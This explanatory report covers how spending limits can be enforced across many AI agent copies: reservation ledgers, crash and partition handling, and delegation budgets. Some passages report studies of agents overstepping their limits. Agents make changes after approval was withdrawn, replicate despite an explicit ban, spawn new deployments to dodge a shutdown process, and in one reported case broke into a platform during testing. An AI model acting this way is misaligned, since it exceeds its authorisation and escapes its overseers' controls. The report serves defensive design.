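A reservation that is too high ties up money, and one that is too low lets the fleet exceed its limit. Khan's default method estimates a call's cost from the length of the text and adds a safety margin. It typically reserves 4 to 6 times the actual cost.

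| How the software estimates the cost of a call | Reserved, compared with actual cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Text length with a fixed margin (default) | 6.2 times on average, median 2.5 | negligible |
| Text length with an adaptive margin | median 2.1 times | negligible |
| Asking the provider to count the text | 1.0 to 1.1 times | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds |

How much reserving more than the purchase price reduces the number of orders depends on how quickly reservations settle. Suppose the company reserves $300 for each $60 order. It can then have only 33 orders pending at once, compared with 166 if it reserved the exact price. If orders settle within seconds, the fleet can still place 162 a day, four fewer than with exact estimates. If they settle the next day, it can place at most 33.

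Reserving money cautiously can also block a purchase completely. In the study of computer-use agents, the software denied one task because it needed to reserve $0.0398 when the allowance was $0.025.

Builders can improve their estimates by recording them alongside the actual costs and checking which kinds of action cost more than expected. *CADAQUES* (2026) describes a system for automated experiments with limited resources. The system's ledger keeps the declared and settled cost of every action. When the charge exceeds the estimate, the system records the full charge. This is the right choice, because capping the entry at the reserved amount would hide the overspending.

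If estimates are too low, the fleet can still exceed its limit, but only by a bounded amount. Suppose no charge exceeds its reservation by more than d. The gateway admits an order only if settled spending and reservations together stay within the limit, so any overshoot must come from charges that exceed their reservations. With at most K orders in flight, the overshoot is at most K × d. Without reservations, d is the whole charge, which gives the earlier bound of K × c. With 50 orders in flight and delivery fees of up to $8 missing from the estimates, the company could overspend by $400. It can prevent this by putting a maximum total price in each order.

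Reasoning models can make d very large because providers bill for the text these models produce while working through a problem, even when the customer doesn't see it. According to Khan, this text can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer, and the usual cap on answer length doesn't cover it. Suppose a visible answer costs $0.01 and the software reserves $0.05 for the call, but hidden reasoning brings the charge to $0.21. If 1,000 copies each have a call in flight, the fleet can go $160 over its limit. Khan's proof that spending stays within the limit excludes these models for this reason.

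Khan advises first using the provider's own cap on reasoning and including that cap in the reservation. For example, 1,024 tokens (pieces of text) of reasoning at $15 per million cost about 1.5 cents.

### Checking permission at the last moment

A reservation guarantees money is available, but the copy may lose its permission to spend it before the order goes out. Suppose a manager approves a $60 order at 10:00, the copy reserves the money at 10:01, and the manager withdraws the approval at 10:02. If the gateway doesn't check the approval again when it sends the order at 10:03, the company buys something the manager no longer approves. Zhou and Zhang warn about the same problem when an agent keeps working after the agent that delegated the job has changed its plan.

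*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studied how often agents act on approvals that no longer hold. In one experiment, five models each worked through 18 office-style tasks, such as updating a support ticket. Their instructions allowed them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. Some agents received a notice, some had a tool to look up the current status, and some received no signal.

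| Model | Unauthorized changes, no signal | With a notice | With a status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 (answered cases only) | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Notices helped a lot, but the status tool helped only when an agent used it. GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, while Sonnet did in 12. The tasks were artificial, and each ran once per condition, so the figures don't estimate how often this happens in real use.

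An agent's good judgment can't help if the approval changes after the agent's last chance to check it. Santos-Grueiro tested this with LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents. LangChain can pause for a person to approve an action and then carry it out without checking anything again. The models attempted 28 changes whose conditions had shifted during the pause, and LangChain applied all of them. When a check was added at the moment of execution, the software refused all 28.

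The check has to be part of the same indivisible step as the action, for the same reason that a reservation does. Santos-Grueiro compared four setups on 12 authorized and 12 unauthorized cases. With no defense, all 12 unauthorized actions went through. A separate recheck just before the action stopped only three of them and missed every case where the approval disappeared after the recheck. The two versions with an indivisible check stopped all 12. All four setups let the 12 authorized actions through. The recheck's poor result is more important than the indivisible checks' success, which was guaranteed because they applied the same rules that defined which cases were authorized.

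For the purchasing fleet, the last moment is when the gateway releases an order to the supplier. The gateway should then confirm that the approval still stands, that it covers this exact item, price and supplier, and that the reservation is still valid. If another department's system holds the approvals, the gateway can't lock both systems at once. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a single-use, short-lived permit for one exact action. If an approval is withdrawn while a permit is valid, the gateway may still release the order, but only for about the lifetime of the permit. On average, the system took less than a millisecond longer than a simpler program that did the same checks, in a process of about 50 milliseconds.

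In one test, 16 workers tried to change the same record at the same moment, each with permission tied to the record's current version. The first change created a new version, which invalidated the other 15 permissions. The same would happen with a shared pool if the company approved each order on condition that the pool's balance hadn't changed. If 50 copies ordered at once, one would succeed and 49 would have to start again. The condition should instead be that enough money remains.

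### When one copy holds up the others

A copy can also tie up the pool without spending anything. Suppose a copy misreads a quote for $99.50 as $9,950 and reserves that amount. Only $50 remains, so none of the other 999 copies can place a $60 order, even though the fleet is well within its spending limit.

The $100 cap on each copy prevents this mistake if reservations count toward it, but 100 copies with the same fault can still reserve the whole pool. Reservations should therefore expire after a set time and become available to others, as they do in *Pollard*. The gateway must then refuse any order whose reservation has expired, since another copy may already have spent the money.

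Wang points out that a fleet that stays within its limits can still use up a day's budget within seconds of opening. If the company instead releases $1,250 an hour over eight hours, a burst of bad orders at nine o'clock leaves most of the budget for later, and staff have time to notice them.

The purchasing company could set aside $2,000 for the copies that order urgent repair parts, so that other copies can't spend it first, and leave $8,000 in the pool. On a day without urgent repairs, some of the $2,000 would go unspent. Companies that sell access to language models divide computing capacity in a similar way. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) describes how they offer both reserved capacity with guaranteed speed and shared capacity that slows down under load.

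Large orders need their own rule because, when the pool is nearly empty, $60 orders can use money as soon as other reservations release it, and a $2,000 order might never fit. The gateway can queue the large order and hold newly released money for it, but smaller orders then have to wait, even when they are more urgent.

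## Keeping the budget correct through crashes and lost messages

Reservations prevent overspending as long as the gateway eventually receives the actual charge for each order. If a crash or a lost reply hides the charge, returning the reserved money to the pool after a wait can let a fleet exceed its limit.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case with a budget of two payments. A coordinating agent allots one payment each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A reserves its own and sends the request, but no reply arrives. The software in charge declares A dead and refunds its payment to the budget. B spends the refund, and then A's original payment also goes through, making three payments in total.

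| Event | Available | Reserved | Spent, according to the ledger | Payments actually made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B pays | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A sends its request | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The software refunds A's payment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B pays again | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A's payment goes through | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

A longer timeout wouldn't solve the problem. When it ends without a reply, the payment may have happened, may still happen, or may never happen. The software can't tell which, and a refund is safe only if the payment will never happen. The software must therefore never make a reservation spendable again just because time has passed.

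A reservation can still expire before the gateway sends the order, since the gateway will then refuse to send it.

The rule also applies when a daily budget resets. Suppose $3,000 of the purchasing fleet's orders are still unresolved at midnight. If the ledger drops them, suppliers could charge the company $3,000 the next day on top of $10,000 in new orders. If the ledger carries them over, the fleet has $7,000 for new orders until someone finds out what happened to the old ones.

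### One law for the ledger and one for the world

Zhu and Wang require a budget system to obey two conservation laws. The law for the ledger is

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + spent + forfeited = issued

Money in transit is moving from one part of the fleet to another. Quarantined money is set aside for orders that may have been sent but whose outcomes are unknown. Forfeited money is budget that an administrator has permanently given up because nobody could establish what happened to the order.

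The law for effects requires every real payment to match exactly one ledger entry, which no other payment may share. The actual charges for settled payments, plus the full reservations for unresolved and forfeited ones, must never exceed the amount issued.

In the lost-reply case, the ledger law holds in every row because the three ledger columns always add up to 2. The effect law fails in the last row, where a third payment has no entry of its own.

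The ledger law can also fail while the effect law holds. Suppose two copies have access to the same $60 allowance, and each reports to a third copy that $60 is left. If the software adds the two reports together, the ledger shows $120, although the company issued only $60. Until someone spends the extra $60, every real payment still has its own entry and the fleet is within its budget. To prevent this, Zhu and Wang give each unit of the budget a single owner. A copy that combines two allowances has to take both from their owners, and the ledger rejects the request if the allowances overlap.

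A correct ledger limits what the fleet actually spends only if four conditions all hold. Zhu and Wang give a one-unit counterexample for each condition, and the table below restates these for a $60 order.

| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Each unit of the budget has one owner | Two copies reserve the same $60 under different order numbers, and both orders go through |
| Each reservation leads to at most one payment | A supplier processes the same order twice |
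| Receipts report the full charge | A receipt shows $0 for a $60 order, so the ledger returns money that the company has spent |
| The gateway refuses old requests once their money has a new owner | A delayed order goes through after another copy has spent its $60 |

Builders often use order numbers to make retries safe. If a supplier receives the same number twice, it returns the original result instead of processing a second order. This does not stop two orders with different numbers from drawing on the same $60.

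### The life of a reservation

Suppose a copy orders a part for $60, and delivery could add up to $10. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, the order would go through these steps:

1. The ledger moves $70 from available to reserved and saves the complete order, in one indivisible step.
2. The ledger moves the $70 into quarantine and marks the order as ready to send, again in one step.
3. The gateway sends the order under a permanent order number.
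4. A receipt arrives for $64. The ledger records $64 as spent and makes $6 available again.

If the machine crashes between steps 1 and 2, the order can't have gone out, so the ledger can return the $70 after a restart. If it crashes after step 2, the order may have gone out, so the $70 has to stay in quarantine. Some quarantined money will belong to orders that the gateway never sent. But if the ledger quarantined money only after the gateway sent an order, a crash in between could leave the money for a sent order marked as safe to return.

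For the same reason, the ledger has to record reserved and quarantined budget separately. A cleanup program can correctly release reserved budget after a crash, but releasing quarantined budget as well could be a serious mistake.

After a restart, recovery software checks what happened to each quarantined order. A receipt settles the order as usual. The ledger returns the full $70 only if there is proof that the order never went through and a fence, which is a guarantee that the gateway will reject the old request if it arrives later. A fence alone isn't enough because it doesn't cancel an order the gateway has already accepted.

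If the ledger gets neither a receipt nor such a proof, the money stays in quarantine, possibly forever, or an administrator forfeits it. Forfeiture is final, so if a receipt for $64 arrives a month later, the ledger adds a note but still counts the full $70 against the budget. The company may not have lost any actual money, since forfeiture only removes permission to spend it.

How often this happens depends on the suppliers. If a supplier can look up an order by its number and reliably refuse old requests, the company can eventually resolve most uncertain orders. If a supplier only issues receipts, a lost receipt may leave the money stuck for good. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the ledger can be internally consistent without limiting what the company actually pays.

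Quarantine can tie up a lot of money at once because copies share suppliers. If a large supplier's system fails while 50 orders of $70 each are pending, $3,500 goes into quarantine, which is over a third of the day's budget. A faulty copy could also keep creating orders with no clear outcome, so quarantined money should count toward that copy's $100 cap, as reservations do.

Checking on old orders can introduce errors. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment service for AI agents that looks up the status of unresolved payments. In an early version, one program read that a payment was still pending and then paused. A second program recorded the payment's final outcome, and then the first submitted its older answer. Both answers had been true when the programs read them, but the service treated them as a contradiction and could never close the account.

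The researchers fixed this by locking the journal, the service's record of payments, during each lookup. For lookups without a lock, they attached a version number to each answer so that the service could reject outdated answers. With locking, slow lookups delay other updates, so a fleet with many unresolved orders would probably do better with version numbers.

The same service handles allowances for whole tasks, and it doesn't release an allowance just because an agent has stopped. If a task has claimed a $300 allowance from a $500 trip budget, the allowance stays reserved even after someone retires it, because payments may still be under way. The service does release an allowance that no task ever claimed.

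### Escrow and bounded counters

These methods build on database research from the 1980s. A database normally locks a record while a transaction changes it, so a transaction that waits an hour for someone's approval would hold up everyone else who needs the record. O'Neil's 1986 paper *The Escrow Transactional Method* proposed setting aside only the quantity the transaction might need.

The database accepts a request only if it can guarantee that the update will still be possible later, no matter which other accepted updates go through or in what order. Suppose an account contains $600, and three transactions have set aside $100, $200 and $250. A fourth request for $100 fails, because only $50 would be left if the first three all went through. If the $200 transaction is then canceled, the request would succeed if retried.

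O'Neil also made these guarantees survive a crash by storing a separate record for each request, with the transaction's identity and the amount, alongside the balance. If the database recorded only the range of possible final balances, it would hold just "$50 to $600" after the first three requests. After a crash, that range wouldn't show how much to give back when a particular transaction failed. A fleet's ledger needs a separate entry for each reservation for the same reason.

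Other researchers extended escrow to databases that keep the same number at several sites. In many of these, each site updates its own copy and the sites merge their changes later. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018), a survey of data structures that merge in this way, points out that ordinary versions of these structures can't enforce an overall limit. Two sites can each make a withdrawal that is acceptable on its own but together overdraw the account, and the overdraft shows up only when the sites merge. A bounded counter prevents this by dividing the permitted withdrawals among the sites in advance.

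*Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with three sites. A counter starts at 40 and must not fall below 10, so there are 30 rights to subtract 1. The first site receives all 30 and sends 10 to each of the others. The second site later adds 1 to the counter, which creates another right.

| Site | Rights created | Received | Sent | Used | Left |
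|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Third | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The counter is now 40 + 1 − 11 = 30, which is 20 above the minimum, and the sites have 5 + 7 + 8 = 20 rights left. Each site can use its own rights without contacting the others.

This is safe even if a site has old information about the others. Only the site itself can use or send away its rights, so its records of what it has used and sent are always complete. The only thing its records might be missing is a transfer from another site, in which case it will underestimate the rights it can use. Repeated messages do no harm either, because every figure a site records can only grow, and when two sites merge their records, they keep the larger figure.

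Balegas and colleagues built two versions on top of Riak, an existing database. Both kept the counter within its limits, and most users waited much less than with a system in which the sites had to agree on each update. The version that ran in the users' own software slowed down when many users updated the same counter, as 1,000 copies sharing a budget would. The version that ran on servers handled that load well.

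A bounded counter alone wouldn't have prevented the lost-reply error, because it tracks numbers in a database, not payments. A builder has to combine it with quarantine.

### Two data centers with $600 left

Suppose the purchasing company runs its copies in two data centers, East and West, and has $600 left for the day. It assigns $300 to each. East has eight orders to place at $60 each, and West has one.

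While the two can communicate, the split barely hinders the fleet. East places five orders, runs out of money and asks West for $180. West sends it and still has $120, enough for its own order. The fleet buys all nine items for $540.

Suppose the link between the data centers fails before East asks for the money, but both can still reach suppliers. This is a network partition, in which parts of a system keep running but can't reach each other. East can place only five of its eight orders, while West places one and has $240 left unused.

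| Arrangement when the link fails | East's orders (of 8) | West's orders (of 1) | Money left | Most they could spend on a busier day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rely on the last known balance of $600 | 8 | 1 | $60 | $1,200 |
| $300 each | 5 | 1 | $240 | $600 |
| $480 for East and $120 for West | 8 | 1 | $60 | $600 |
| All $600 for East | 8 | 0 | $120 | $600 |

Relying on the last known balance works on this day, so a trial with light demand would not reveal the danger. On a busier day, each data center could place ten orders, leaving both ledgers with a balance of $0. If the software merged them by keeping the latest value, the balance would still be $0, and nothing in it would show that the company had spent $1,200.

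The link could also fail during a transfer. If West has deducted $180 but has no confirmation from East, West must not take the money back after a timeout, since East may already have spent it. Zhu and Wang give each transfer a record that can change only once, to either accepted or canceled. If the data centers can't decide which, the $180 stays in transit and neither can use it.

### Why the last $60 can't stay spendable on both sides

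Zhu and Wang prove that no rule can keep the whole balance available in both data centers during a partition without risking an overspend.

Suppose $60 is left, the company hasn't assigned it to either data center, and the link fails. The rule has to let either data center spend the money using only its own information. Consider three possible afternoons:

- Only East receives a request for a $60 order. The rule has to approve it.
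- Only West receives a request. The rule has to approve that one too.
- Both receive a request. East has exactly the same information as when it was the only one with a request, so it approves. West approves for the same reason, and the company spends $120.

The proof assumes only a period in which neither side can find out what the other has done, so it holds even without crashes or faulty storage.

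Random choices don't solve the problem. If each data center approved requests at random half the time, it would turn down half of the safe ones. When both received a request, both would still approve a quarter of the time. A timetable that let East spend in even hours and West in odd hours could work, but it assigns the money to one side at a time and depends on both clocks being right.

The company might also try to leave a safety margin. If each data center may spend up to x while the link is down, the two can spend 2x together. Keeping the total within $600 limits x to $300, which amounts to giving each data center an exclusive share.

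The owner therefore has to choose between giving each data center an exclusive share of the budget and keeping a single shared balance. Exclusive shares may leave money idle in one data center while the other runs out. If they share a balance, at least one of them must stop using it when the link fails. A single balance is simpler and works for office supplies, where refusing orders for an hour does little harm. For urgent repair parts, the company would do better to keep some money in each data center.

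Zhu and Wang suggest dividing the budget according to expected demand, keeping small emergency reserves in several places, and moving budget before any planned disconnection. If the forecasts are wrong, more of the budget will sit unused, but the fleet will still stay within its limit.

### Three other designs and their evidence

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), *Agent Contracts* and *Agent libOS* also use budgets to limit what agents can do. They protect against different failures, so a builder can't simply choose the one with the strongest guarantee.

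| Design | Main guarantee | Main assumptions | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Contracts* | Budgets given to helpers never add up to more than the parent's budget | No single action uses more than what remains, and no late payments arrive | Four experiments with language-model agents |
| *Agent libOS* | After a crash, the software doesn't blindly repeat an action with an unknown outcome | The runtime, storage and host computer work correctly | 33 tasks, plus 42 runs with real models |
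| Ciliberto and colleagues | The agreed limits hold at every moment, including during an action | The descriptions of the tools cover every possible outcome, and the enforcement software works correctly | Computer-checked proofs |
| Zhu and Wang | Both conservation laws hold through crashes, retries and partitions | All payments go through the gateway, no charge exceeds its reservation, and receipts are truthful | Model checking and ten local crash tests |

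In *Agent Contracts*, a contract specifies an agent's inputs, outputs, skills, resources, time limit, success criteria and ending conditions. Every contract ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated, and the system can then release the contract's resources. If the reply to a payment request is lost and the contract expires before the payment is resolved, the system could return the money to the parent as unspent, and the parent could spend it again.

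The software also checks resources between actions, so one large call can exceed the budget before the next check. In the experiments, contracts cut the amount of text agents used by 90% in tasks they repeat and refine. In a test with three agents and 50 research topics, the helpers' budgets never exceeded the parent's. None of these experiments tested crashes or partitions.

*Agent libOS* describes a system that saves a record of each action and reserves its budget before the action goes out. If a crash leaves the outcome unknown, the system still treats it as unknown after the restart. It may look for a receipt if the provider supports this, but it must not conclude from a missing reply that nothing happened. In the lost-reply case, this would keep A's payment reserved.

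The system completed all 33 test tasks, with no unauthorized effects in 119 checks. In the runs with real models, all 12 trials of complete workflows were safe. These tests covered a single runtime, so they provide no evidence about how the system behaves when two data centers lose contact.

Ciliberto and colleagues go further by requiring an agent to prove that each action is safe before it can run. In their example, a travel agency's agent has a budget of €2,000, including fees. To book a hotel for €900, it must submit a formal proof that its total commitments will stay within €2,000 whatever the hotel's system does. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and refuses the booking if the proof is wrong. The guarantee holds even if the agent is trying to exceed the budget.

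Tool descriptions have to include errors and timeouts as well as normal replies. If a booking times out, an agent that wants to reuse the €900 must prove that the booking can no longer go through, and a timeout doesn't prove that. But if the booking tool's description omits late completions, the Airlock could accept a valid proof and the agent could still exceed its budget.

So far the design covers one agent under one contract. If the purchasing company gave each of its 1,000 copies a separate contract, the limits would again apply to each copy rather than to the whole fleet. Putting the fleet behind one Airlock would limit the total. But the Airlock runs actions one at a time, so the copies would have to wait for one another's orders unless the ordering tool returned before the supplier confirmed.

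Zhu and Wang tested their protocol partly by model checking, in which a program explores every state that a small model of the protocol can reach. With two units of budget and two agents, the program found 16,592 states, none of which broke the rules. When they changed the model to refund money after a timeout, the program quickly found a sequence of steps that overspent the budget.

Zhu and Wang also ran the protocol as two programs with separate databases on one computer and killed the programs nine times at awkward moments, such as just before or after saving a reservation. All ten test cases stayed within the budget. The tests used no language models or real suppliers, and others can't yet repeat the tests because Zhu and Wang haven't released the software.

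Nandi and colleagues ran 864 sequences of events, including lost replies and restarts, against a simulated payment provider. The service resolved 768 of them and correctly left 96 open because a payment could still go through. An earlier prototype, which lacked some of the later service's protections, made nine requests to the test system of the payment company Stripe and took a total of $2 in test money.

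None of this evidence comes from a deployed fleet. *Agent Contracts* describes the closest thing, an accident in late 2025 in which two of a company's four research agents got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. That system had no budget, so the accident shows why limits are necessary but not whether any of these designs would work in daily use. For a company with two data centers, the most important gap is that Zhu and Wang's crash tests didn't include moving money from one data center's ledger to the other's.

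## Deciding which copies count and who keeps the count

Even a ledger that survives crashes and lost messages limits only the spending that passes through it. Suppose the purchasing company's gateway limits its 1,000 copies to $10,000 a day in total. If the marketing department starts 200 more copies of the same model and gives them its own payment card, the ledger won't record what they spend. The company could lose far more than $10,000 even though every figure in the ledger is correct. It therefore has to decide which copies and actions the limit covers, and find someone who can see all of them.

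### Where to draw the boundary

A limit can cover one task, one user, one company, everything that runs on one model, or everything that uses one resource. A different party is suited to keeping the count in each case.

| What the limit covers | Who can keep the ledger | What that party can't see |
|---|---|---|
| One task | The deployer (the organization that puts the agents to work) | The same user's tasks in other systems |
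| One user | The service the user logs in to | The user's other accounts, and agents on other services |
| One company | The company's own gateway | Agents that staff run on personal accounts or cards |
| Everything on one model | The model provider | Other models, downloaded weights on other people's machines, and most of what happens after an agent calls a tool |
| Everything that touches one resource | The resource's owner, or a public authority if many owners share it | Harm that the same copies do elsewhere |

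A limit on total harm should cover everyone who can contribute to that harm. The $10,000 is the company's money, so the limit should cover everyone who can spend it, including the marketing department. The company's bank can provide a second check, because a spending limit on the account applies to any copy that pays from it. However, the bank has no record of which copy placed an order or why.

A model provider can see activity across all its customers but little of what results from it. It can count how much text its model produces for all of them, and it may see, for example, a request to place an order. It usually can't see whether the supplier accepted the order or whether the goods were worth the price.

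A company's gateway misses agents the company doesn't know about. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) believe that most organizations already have agents running without approval. A gateway also misses actions that bypass it, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

Sometimes no company can keep the count. The 150 copies that pump from one aquifer may work for 150 farmers and run on several models. Only a water authority with a meter on every pump could hold them to 100 units a day.

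### What a $500 limit means in three products

In three products that cap spending on language models, the total allowed depends heavily on a setting. The caps cover the cost of calls to models, not the price of goods the agents buy. Suppose the company wants its 1,000 copies to spend at most $500 a day on model calls and enters that figure in each product. The settings described here applied in November 2026 for Redpanda, September for Cloudflare and August for Docker.

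According to Redpanda's *Set Up Budgets*, the default budget gives each agent its own pool of $500 a day, so 1,000 agents can spend $500,000 a day. The pool is tied to the agent's name, so 1,000 copies running under one name would share $500. The default budget doesn't cover calls that users make directly, and calls that a subscription pays for count as $0. If the gateway can't read the budgets or the spending so far, it lets the request through, whereas the budget-safety theorem assumes that the request is blocked.

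Cloudflare's *Spend limits* describes one shared pool for each rule, unless the customer splits it by a label such as `agent_id`. A $500 limit then gives each label its own $500. The customer's software normally supplies the label, so a faulty program that invented a new one for each request might never reach the limit. Cloudflare's login system can supply a verified user ID instead. The customer could also set two rules, a shared limit of $500 and a split limit of $5. Each request has to satisfy both, so invented labels would get around only the $5 limit.

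Cloudflare records the cost of a request after it finishes, so a burst of simultaneous requests can exceed its spending limit. The limit covers only models with known prices. A customer can also switch to a cheaper model when the budget for the main one runs out. Spending then continues unless another rule covers the cheaper model.

Docker's product has no budget by default. If the customer sets one for a run, all the agents in that run share it. Docker's *Budget* explains that with separate allowances, a run could spend N times the cap by starting N sub-agents. The cost cap doesn't count models without a known price, such as a model on the company's own server, but Docker shows a warning, and the customer can enter a price or add a cap on the amount of text. Each new session also starts with a new budget.

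| Setting, with $500 entered as the limit | What 1,000 copies can spend on model calls |
|---|---|
| Redpanda, 1,000 named agents on the default budget | $500,000 a day |
| Redpanda, all copies under one agent name | About $500 a day |
| Cloudflare, one shared pool | About $500 a day, plus requests in flight |
| Cloudflare, split by label | $500,000 a day, or more if the labels change |
| Docker, all copies in one session | About $500 for the session, plus turns in flight and calls to unpriced models |
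| Docker, each copy in its own session | $500,000 for each round of sessions |

An owner who reads only the number on the settings page can be wrong about the total by a factor of 1,000.

### Budgets for copies that start other copies

Suppose a copy with a $100 budget starts three helpers, each of those starts three more, and each of those starts another three. There are now 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 copies. If every helper inherits a $100 cap, the copies can spend $4,000 in total. If each helper's budget comes out of the budget of the copy that started it, they can spend only $100 in total, and the ledger can enforce this limit without an accurate count of the copies.

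In Zhu and Wang's protocol, the ledger creates a child copy's budget and deducts it from the parent's in one indivisible step. For example, a parent with $100 could give $30 to each of three children and keep $10. When a child finishes, its unspent money can go back to the parent, but money for orders with unknown outcomes has to stay in quarantine.

None of those four copies could afford a $60 order. Docker's approach avoids that problem by letting parents and children spend from one pool. Both approaches cap the total at $100, as long as no copy can start a helper outside the ledger. A copy that could start one could give it work without spending its own budget, much as Armstrong's robot escaped an impact penalty by building a second robot.

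Some proposals write the limit into each agent's credential instead. *AIP* (2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, in which an agent that delegates a job adds a signed block to a chain of permissions. The block can narrow the permissions it passes on but not widen them. Checking a chain five levels deep takes less than a millisecond, and the system rejected all 600 attacks in a test.

The credential can include a spending ceiling, but Zhu and Wang point out that the ceiling applies to each credential separately and is not a running balance. Suppose a copy has a credential for $100 and issues one for $100 to each of three helpers. All three are valid because none has a higher ceiling than the parent's, so the helpers can spend $300 in total. A supplier that checks one helper's credential cannot tell from it what the other two have bought.

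A signed ceiling is still useful as a per-copy limit, because it stops a helper from claiming more authority than its parent had. To limit the total, the gateway also has to find the account behind the credential and reserve the money in the ledger before each purchase.

### Telling agents not to replicate

An owner might try to limit the number of copies by telling agents not to create any. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* first reported an experiment that tested a similar instruction. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) developed the experiment further in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*.

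Each agent handled requests for an online service on a cluster of computers. When the service became overloaded, the agent had to bring its queue and response time back to healthy levels. The instructions didn't mention replication, but the agent could use commands to start more copies of its own service. The researchers ran ten trials on each of 21 models. Three running copies were enough for the task, and the researchers counted any more as overuse.

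They then gave four of the models a stricter version, with a sentence saying the agent was "not permitted to consume or interfere with any cluster resources". A third version kept that sentence and added that an agent would be shut down and replaced if it failed.

| Model | Trials with replication, original task | With the ban | With the ban and the shutdown threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
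| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (without extended reasoning) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen3-32B (without extended reasoning) | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The ban made a large difference to two models and almost none to the others. Among the Claude models, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating in Zhang and colleagues' results, although they write that the Claude models stopped. Claude Sonnet 4 still created copies in every trial, but never more than the task needed. The researchers also conclude that the shutdown threat made o4-mini more willing to break the rule, but its replication rate rose by only one trial in ten, which could easily be chance, and its overuse rose from no trials to two.

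Starting more copies is a normal way to fix an overloaded service, so the results from the original task don't show that the models had a goal of spreading. The ban also conflicted with the task, since an agent that followed it had few ways to reduce the load. For o4-mini and the Claude models, each new copy was another program that called the same model over the internet, and the weights stayed where they were. All of these models are now well over a year old.

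In a second scenario, the agent had to keep a service available while an automatic process kept shutting down parts of it. The agent could do this by creating a new deployment, a separately managed group of copies that the process wasn't shutting down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in seven of ten trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in four. A count that covered only the original deployment would have missed these copies.

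In both scenarios, the agents could start copies without permission from a ledger. The purchasing company should instead require agents to start copies through the gateway, which would reserve a budget and then register the copy before starting it. The agents' credentials should not let them start copies any other way.

### When several copies count as one agent

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) examines a related problem in law. It distinguishes "thin" identity, which connects an AI's actions to a responsible person, from "thick" identity, which groups together AIs that pursue the same stable goals. The law needs thick identity to penalize AIs themselves, because a penalty that falls on the wrong AI won't deter the one that did the harm. The paper lists six difficulties, most of which are less serious for a limit on total harm.

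| Difficulty | Effect on a fleet's spending limit |
|---|---|
| An agent starts 17 copies of itself, which could be one agent or 18 | None for a shared pool, but a cap on each agent needs a definition |
| Agents built on different models work together | One model provider's ledger misses the others |
| An agent's weights, instructions and memory change little by little | The budget should belong to an account, so that an update doesn't start a new one |
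| Some copies last for moments and others for years | Charges and unresolved orders must stay in the ledger after a copy ends |
| Someone duplicates an agent along with its context | Both copies may have a note saying that $40 is left, but the ledger must let them spend it only once |
| Behavior is a poor guide to an agent's goals | None for adding up charges, but it is harder to predict which copies will cooperate |

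A ledger of total spending doesn't need to include the copies' goals, because a dollar is gone no matter which copy spent it or why. Goals matter more when the company estimates how many copies could fail together or help one another get around the limit.

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a new kind of legal entity run by AIs and owned by identified people. An AI manager holds the A-corp's secret key and issues limited credentials to other AIs, for example to make purchases of up to $100. Anyone dealing with these AIs checks the credential and doesn't have to work out how many agents there are.

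An A-corp could limit spending. If the purchasing company put $10,000 into one, the copies could spend no more than that unless the A-corp borrowed or earned money. But they could still cause more than $10,000 of harm to other people. The proposal gives owners limited liability by default, so victims could bear the rest, although courts could make owners pay in cases such as fraud or inadequate funding.

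An owner could also set up 20 A-corps with $10,000 each and put $200,000 at risk. Arbel and colleagues expect registration costs, funding requirements and the inconvenience of running many entities to discourage this, but these may not deter an owner who has much to gain. A limit on the owner would need a ledger that counts all of the owner's A-corps together, and the proposal's public record of ownership would make that ledger easier to keep.

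### A master control for replicants

Blycha and colleagues propose a master control over an agent and all its "replicants", their term for the further agents it creates, including copies of itself. The control sets combined ceilings for the whole collection. It can also limit how many replicants an agent creates, how many generations deep they go, and where they run. It is part of a larger legal and technical design in which a register links every agent to a responsible person or company.

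Before an agent can replicate, software checks the request against this policy and registers the new agent as a child of its creator. The child's permissions can't exceed its creator's. If the owner revokes the first agent's authority, every agent below it loses authority too. The master control also caps how often the whole collection may ask a person for help, which would protect staff from receiving 1,000 requests at once. An agent can't approve a request from a replicant it created.

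This design rightly limits the agents' combined spending, because a combined ceiling doesn't grow as agents replicate. However, the ceiling only works if a ledger enforces it by reserving money before each purchase.

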